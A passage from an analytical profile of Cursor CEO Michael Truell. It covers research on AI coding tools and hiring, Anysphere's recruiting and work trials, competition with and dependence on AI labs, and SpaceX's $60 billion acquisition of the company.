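In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) provide better evidence on cause. They followed 5,425 large companies that already used GitHub's business service. In a simple comparison, adopting Copilot was associated with having 1.8% more software engineers, but growing companies were more likely to adopt it. The researchers therefore used the dates when each company's GitHub contract came up for review. Companies had set these dates before Copilot's business version existed, and an early review gave GitHub an early chance to sell Copilot. Among companies whose adoption depended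 on this timing, Copilot reduced hiring of technical staff by 36%, though the confidence interval runs from 3 to 65%. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%, while junior hiring for systems and infrastructure jobs did not change.

Raymond and Dillon detected no change in the number of people leaving, so these companies were cutting back on hiring while keeping the engineers they had. This weakens Truell's argument in the short run. The effect is worst for people trying to enter the profession, whom he did not discuss separately. The data end in June 2025, before agents were common, and leave out new and small companies, where cheaper software might create jobs first.

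## Hiring, refused offers and the sale to SpaceX

Truell's main regret about hiring was doing too little of it. "We actually hired too slow to begin with", he told Lenny's Podcast in May 2025, when Anysphere was approaching 60 employees, though he said founders often think they hired too fast. He had held back on purpose because he thought the product depended on an exceptional group of engineers and researchers, but he also admitted that the founders weren't very good at recruiting.

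At first the founders looked too much for people who, like them, were very young and had the usual credentials from well-known schools. Some of their best early colleagues were much further into their careers. Truell still hired young people, but said some of the excellent ones were not quite "straight out of central casting".

He wanted people who were curious and liked to experiment, because so much of the product had yet to be invented. He also wanted honesty, bluntness and a touch of pessimism, to keep the company level-headed amid the noise about AI. He preferred people who cared more about doing good work than about outside praise. He said that hiring such people had let the engineers work with very little formal process, though he thought they would benefit from slightly more.

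Many of the people he wanted weren't looking for a job, and he pursued some of them for years. He regularly searches GitHub and X for engineers, according to *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell*, Goel and Rollet's profile for Business Insider. He also recruited from Cursor's server on Discord, a chat service, where users reported faults and swapped tips. Lake reported that he said in his June 2026 keynote that "we actually hired many members" of it. Someone who has spent months filing useful bug reports has shown interest and some skill, whatever school they went to. But such people already like the product, so they may be less likely to question its direction.

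### The work trial

Candidates spend two days in the office on a project from a standard list, usually in a frozen copy of Cursor's code. They get a desk and a company laptop, work mostly alone and eat with the team. Truell told Rachitsky that the company does not use what they produce. He said the trial need not take much more of employees' time than an ordinary day of interviews, because they can spread the same hours over two days. He had expected to drop the trial after the first few hires, but the company kept it.

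Truell believes the trial shows whether someone can take a realistic project from start to finish and whether colleagues want to be around them. It also helped win candidates over in the early days, when the product was poor and the team was the main attraction.

A test this similar to the job probably does show something about how a person would do it. But Truell sees only how the people he hired turned out, so he can't know how many good engineers the trial rejected. The trial also rules out anyone who can't take two days away from a job or from caring for someone.

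Goel and Rollet report that the trials are unpaid and can last for weeks. One self-described former interviewee called them "exploitative and unethical" on Reddit. A former employee recalled a late-night email asking them to come in at nine the next morning for a series of coding projects. The same person said that a candidate for a management job spent a month on trial and met almost the whole team before the company decided it could "probably do better". Goel and Rollet do not specify whether that candidate was paid. The company declined to comment on the article.

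These accounts come from very few people, none of them named, and the former employee described the month-long trial partly to show how high the company's standards were. Truell said that nobody uses the candidates' work, which addresses the suspicion that Anysphere was getting free labor but not the burden on candidates. He was also defending a two-day trial. Management is harder to test than coding, but if two days reveal as much as he believes, a month is hard to justify.

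### Why he expected one winner

Truell began his case for building a large independent company by arguing that coding tools could still become much better. He compared the market to search engines around 2000 and to personal computers in the decades before that. In both markets, a company could keep improving its product by spending on research. He concluded that competitors can overtake even a well-entrenched leader.

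He thought this was bad for established companies such as Microsoft. When a product has little room to improve, a big company can bundle a good-enough version with its other software and most customers will accept it. But coding tools still differed a lot, and programmers could easily try several and switch. He added that most of the people behind the first version of Copilot had since left for other jobs.

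Yet he also expected a single company to make "the general tool that builds almost all the world's software", while others served niches. He said it was "to be determined" whether Anysphere would be that company.

Truell predicted a lasting winner, even in a market where anyone can be overtaken, because he thought research brings economies of scale. He argued that the company with the most users has the most money to spend on improvements and learns the most from what those users do, much as search engines learned from clicks, so it can keep making the next big advance itself. But this argument favors whoever can spend the most, and in 2025 that was the AI labs that supplied Anysphere.

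Truell believed that a specialist could beat its suppliers by combining their models. When a programmer asked Cursor for a change, one of Anysphere's small models searched the code for the relevant parts. A large outside model then sketched the change, and another small model quickly turned the sketch into complete edits. Anysphere could choose the best outside model for the middle step and train its own models where the large ones were too slow or expensive. At Fortune's conference in December 2025, Truell compared the labs' coding products to a "concept car" built around an engine, and Cursor to a whole car that could use the best engines on the market. The comparison holds only while the labs are willing to sell Anysphere their models at prices that leave it some profit.

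Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, expected several companies to do well. He told Garfinkle that the market was "a winner-take-some, or a winner-take-most". The six developers and founders she interviewed all used some mixture of Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other tools. Six people is too small a sample to show who is right, and a market may look mixed for years before one company dominates it. But by March 2026 Truell was saying that the market was "standardizing on a couple solutions", which is closer to Cherny's view than to what Truell had said ten months earlier.

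### OpenAI's approaches

OpenAI invested early in Anysphere through its startup fund. CNBC reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had approached Anysphere about an acquisition in 2024 and again in early 2025, without success. TechCrunch reported that Anysphere was growing too fast to be interested in a sale. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, and it isn't clear that the talks ever led to a formal offer.

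Truell's view of such approaches is known mainly from other people's accounts. A former employee said he would dismiss talk of an acquisition by telling staff, "It's a big risk, or a big bet, that we're making." Ali Partovi, the early investor, told Goel and Rollet that Truell had the ambition and self-confidence to hold out longer than most founders, though Partovi had no inside knowledge of the SpaceX deal. Waiting paid off financially, as SpaceX's price was 24 times investors' valuation of the company at the start of 2025.

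### Dependence on Anthropic

After turning OpenAI away, Anysphere still depended on the labs, most of all on Anthropic. For a time, Anthropic also depended on Anysphere. One employee familiar with the numbers told Goel and Rollet that Cursor had once accounted for roughly 40 to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Before Claude Code came out, Anthropic executives privately assured Anysphere's leaders that it was more a research effort than a major commercial product, according to a person familiar with the discussions. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was $2.5 billion, about half a billion more than Cursor's. Anthropic did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

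Anthropic had also shown that it could withdraw its models when it cut off Windsurf, another coding startup that OpenAI was negotiating to buy. Price was a more immediate threat, because Anthropic could sell Claude Code at prices Anysphere could not reasonably match. "Anthropic is trying to drown out Cursor," one venture capitalist told Garfinkle. In February 2026 a startup called Valon stopped using Cursor, which led people to post that the product was dead. Anysphere also lost its head of engineering, and two of its engineers, Jason Ginsberg and Andrew Milich, left for Musk's AI company, xAI.

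Truell had called the emergency meeting of January 5, 2026 because of the threat from Claude Code, before the posts about Valon appeared. As two employees recalled it, the message was that Anysphere must not get left behind. It would cancel unnecessary meetings, and people might have to switch teams that week. Afterwards the company studied the pricing of Claude Code and Codex in detail and met its largest customers to reassure them. Executives decided to put more effort into Composer to reduce the company's reliance on the labs and gain more control over prices.

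This was a change of strategy. Truell had told Rachitsky in 2025 that the founders never planned to train a model from scratch, since excellent ones already existed and copying that work seemed like misplaced effort. Composer was a compromise in which Anysphere took an open model from Moonshot, which had already paid for the expensive first stage of training, and trained it further for coding. The company says that Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, is more than 85% its own work, though the model still began as someone else's and it is unclear what the percentage measures.

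Composer was cheap and fairly good. It beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, though Composer 2 came in behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Garfinkle reported. By June Anysphere was training a much larger model from scratch, with 10 to 20 times more computing power than it had ever used, according to Lake. It did not have enough chips to do that alone.

### From partnership to sale

On March 21, 2026, Fortune published Garfinkle's profile, in which Truell said he wanted to build a "long-lasting, independent, generational company" for professional developers. Exactly a month later, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Anysphere later that year for $60 billion. Truell's post that day mentioned a partnership to "scale up Composer" but not the possible sale. The news surprised many employees.

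If the purchase fell through, SpaceX would pay Anysphere $10 billion for their work together, Fortune (2026) reported at the time. SpaceX later disclosed in a stock-market filing that this consisted of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in free computing power. Anysphere was also reportedly in talks to raise $2 billion from investors at a $50 billion valuation, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

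The partnership gave Anysphere access to Colossus, a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February, got help with coding, where its Grok models were weak. SpaceX was now also using the Cursor data that the founders had meant to use for their own models. Musk posted that recent versions of Grok had improved significantly after training on "a lot" of it.

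The companies signed a binding agreement on June 16, days after SpaceX's shares began trading, as Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. SpaceX would pay entirely in its own shares. The four founders each held 4.5% of Anysphere, according to Nusca (2026) in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*. Each stake was worth about $2.7 billion at the agreed price, though what the founders eventually receive depends on SpaceX's share price.

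SpaceX released Grok 4.5, a model trained alongside Cursor, on July 8, and Musk described it as "an Opus-class model, but faster", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The merger took effect on August 14 and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026).

Truell said little in public about his reasons. In April he called the partnership a step toward building "the best place to code with AI", and in June he said he was "excited to join forces" with SpaceX, as Combs reported. The company gave a fuller explanation on the day the sale closed. Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run and offer them to customers at lower prices.

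### Since the sale

Musk addressed Anysphere's staff by video on the day the sale closed. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Gizmodo pointed out that the account comes from five anonymous insiders.

Staff had already learned that the Cursor name would probably be dropped, according to PYMNTS's *Cursor Brand Name May Not Survive SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). SpaceX dropped the name but kept the logo on November 30, when it combined the editor and its own terminal-based coding tool as Grok Build. According to Faisal's *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (2026), SpaceX said that a small team using the product's own agents had rewritten the app in a few weeks, after the company first expected the job to take several months.

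Customers can still use models from other companies, including Anthropic and Google, but that choice looks less secure. OpenAI announced in August that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12. It has since extended the deadline without giving a new one, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, as Ehsan (2026) argued in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, but the product is now named after one supplier's models.

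Truell's exact position inside SpaceX is unclear. He was chief executive when the companies signed the agreement, and the company's statement on the closing mentions neither him nor a successor.

### Whether he abandoned his position

The simplest reading is that Truell changed his position. He said he wanted an independent company, and a month later Anysphere had agreed to a possible sale, even though its revenue was growing quickly and investors were reportedly ready to put in more money. He may have spoken to Garfinkle some weeks before her article appeared, and he may have been sincere, but he presented independence as something he wanted for its own sake.

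The other reading is that the need for computing power had changed his options. His plan to combine other companies' models worked best when those companies weren't his rivals. Once Anthropic became a rival, he needed a strong model of his own, and that took chips on a scale few startups could afford. The $2 billion Anysphere was reportedly raising would have paid for less than a quarter of the computing power SpaceX promised to provide if the purchase fell through. Selling also fits his belief in a single winner. If the winner will be whoever can spend the most on research, it makes sense to join a richer company. Someone who shared Cherny's view would have had less reason to sell, because a smaller, independent Cursor could have been one of several survivors.

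Computing power explains the partnership better than it explains the sale, however. If the purchase had fallen through, Anysphere would have stayed independent and still received $8.5 billion worth of computing power. Goel and Rollet write that this applied if either party decided not to go ahead. If they are right, Truell could have kept the company and still got the computing power, but he sold. Fortune described the option as SpaceX's right to buy, which suggests that the decision may no longer have been his after April. In that case, he gave up that choice when he agreed to the partnership.

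Truell could reasonably have feared that $8.5 billion would not last long against competitors who spend more on each new generation of models. That makes the sale defensible, but it does not show that he had to sell. The sale also weakened his argument that Cursor could beat the labs by using models from all of them, because Cursor's owner now competes with the companies whose models Cursor needs.
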